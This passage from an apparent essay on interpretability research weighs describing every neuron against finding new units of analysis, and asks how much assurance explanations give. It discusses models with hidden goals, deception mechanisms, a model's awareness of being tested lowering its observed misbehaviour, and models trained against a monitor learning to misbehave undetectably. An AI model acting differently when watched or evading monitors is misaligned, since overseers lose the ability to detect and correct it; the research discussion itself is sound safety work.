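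A view about components matters much more to people who still want a full explanation. If individual neurons are interpretable, there is less reason to train sparse models or SAEs for MLP blocks, and if they aren't, there is less reason to describe every neuron. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that neurons are often polysemantic and that not all SAE features are interpretable, and concludes that researchers may need either a new basis or methods that bypass components by querying models in natural language.

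The case for patience is that a method may fail without warning if nobody understands why it works. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, a program that shows exactly what other software is doing, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, so insisting on practical results within ten years might rule out the most important discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

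AI agents may weaken the conflict between patience and urgency. Describing neurons can be split into many separate, checkable jobs, so ten times as many agents can do it nearly ten times as fast. Finding a better unit of analysis may depend on one good idea, and extra agents would speed that up less predictably. So the more someone expects from automation, the more attractive the scale programme becomes on a short deadline, provided that neurons are the right parts. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is confident that people can learn to understand AI systems, but says it is an open question whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use.

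### Assurance and the unexplained remainder

One good explanation is enough to identify a mechanism for deception, but researchers can't rule one out unless they know that the unexplained part of the model contains nothing relevant.

At best, the scale programme would produce tested descriptions of nearly every neuron. How much safety this provides depends on where the gaps are. Suppose 3 percent of a model's poles remain undescribed, scattered at random. A mechanism that uses ten poles would almost always include at least one described pole, which would give an investigator somewhere to start. A mechanism that uses three would have no described poles in about one in 37,000 cases, so a model with a million such mechanisms would have about 27 that are completely undescribed.

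The gaps are probably not random. A pole that fires once in a billion tokens is hard to describe because it has so few examples, and a mechanism for rare misbehaviour may well consist of such poles. Existing descriptions are also incomplete. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues left more than a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired even for one neuron at a time, and if researchers simulated every neuron at once, the errors would feed into one another.

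Gao proposes almost exactly this as a measure of progress. Researchers would replace a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations and see whether the model still works. In December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures yet devised. A complete and faithful explanation would offer the strongest assurance of any programme, since researchers could search it for a dangerous mechanism and trust the result. This may be achievable for a small weight-sparse model. In a frontier model, unpacking leaves what Olah calls dark matter, and an architecture like SoLU could worsen the problem if its clear neurons led people to overlook features hidden behind them.

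Asking narrower questions doesn't avoid the problem. One commenter on Gao's post points out that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere would change the answer. The commenter once hoped that good but inconclusive arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the rest of the model.

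Higher-level tools can provide useful evidence about a model, but not certainty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find it 80 percent of the time with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But researchers usually measure the detection rate on model organisms, whose deliberately introduced flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The Sonnet 4.5 result is also uncertain, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so its true rate of misaligned behaviour could have been higher than 8 percent.

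Using these tools can also make them less reliable. If developers train a model until a monitor stops flagging it, the model may behave well, or it may behave badly in ways the monitor can't detect. Choosing between finished models by their monitor scores creates the same pressure, though more weakly. Another of Gao's commenters thinks a deeper understanding would be more robust, because developers could find and fix the cause of a problem instead of training the model to avoid warnings.
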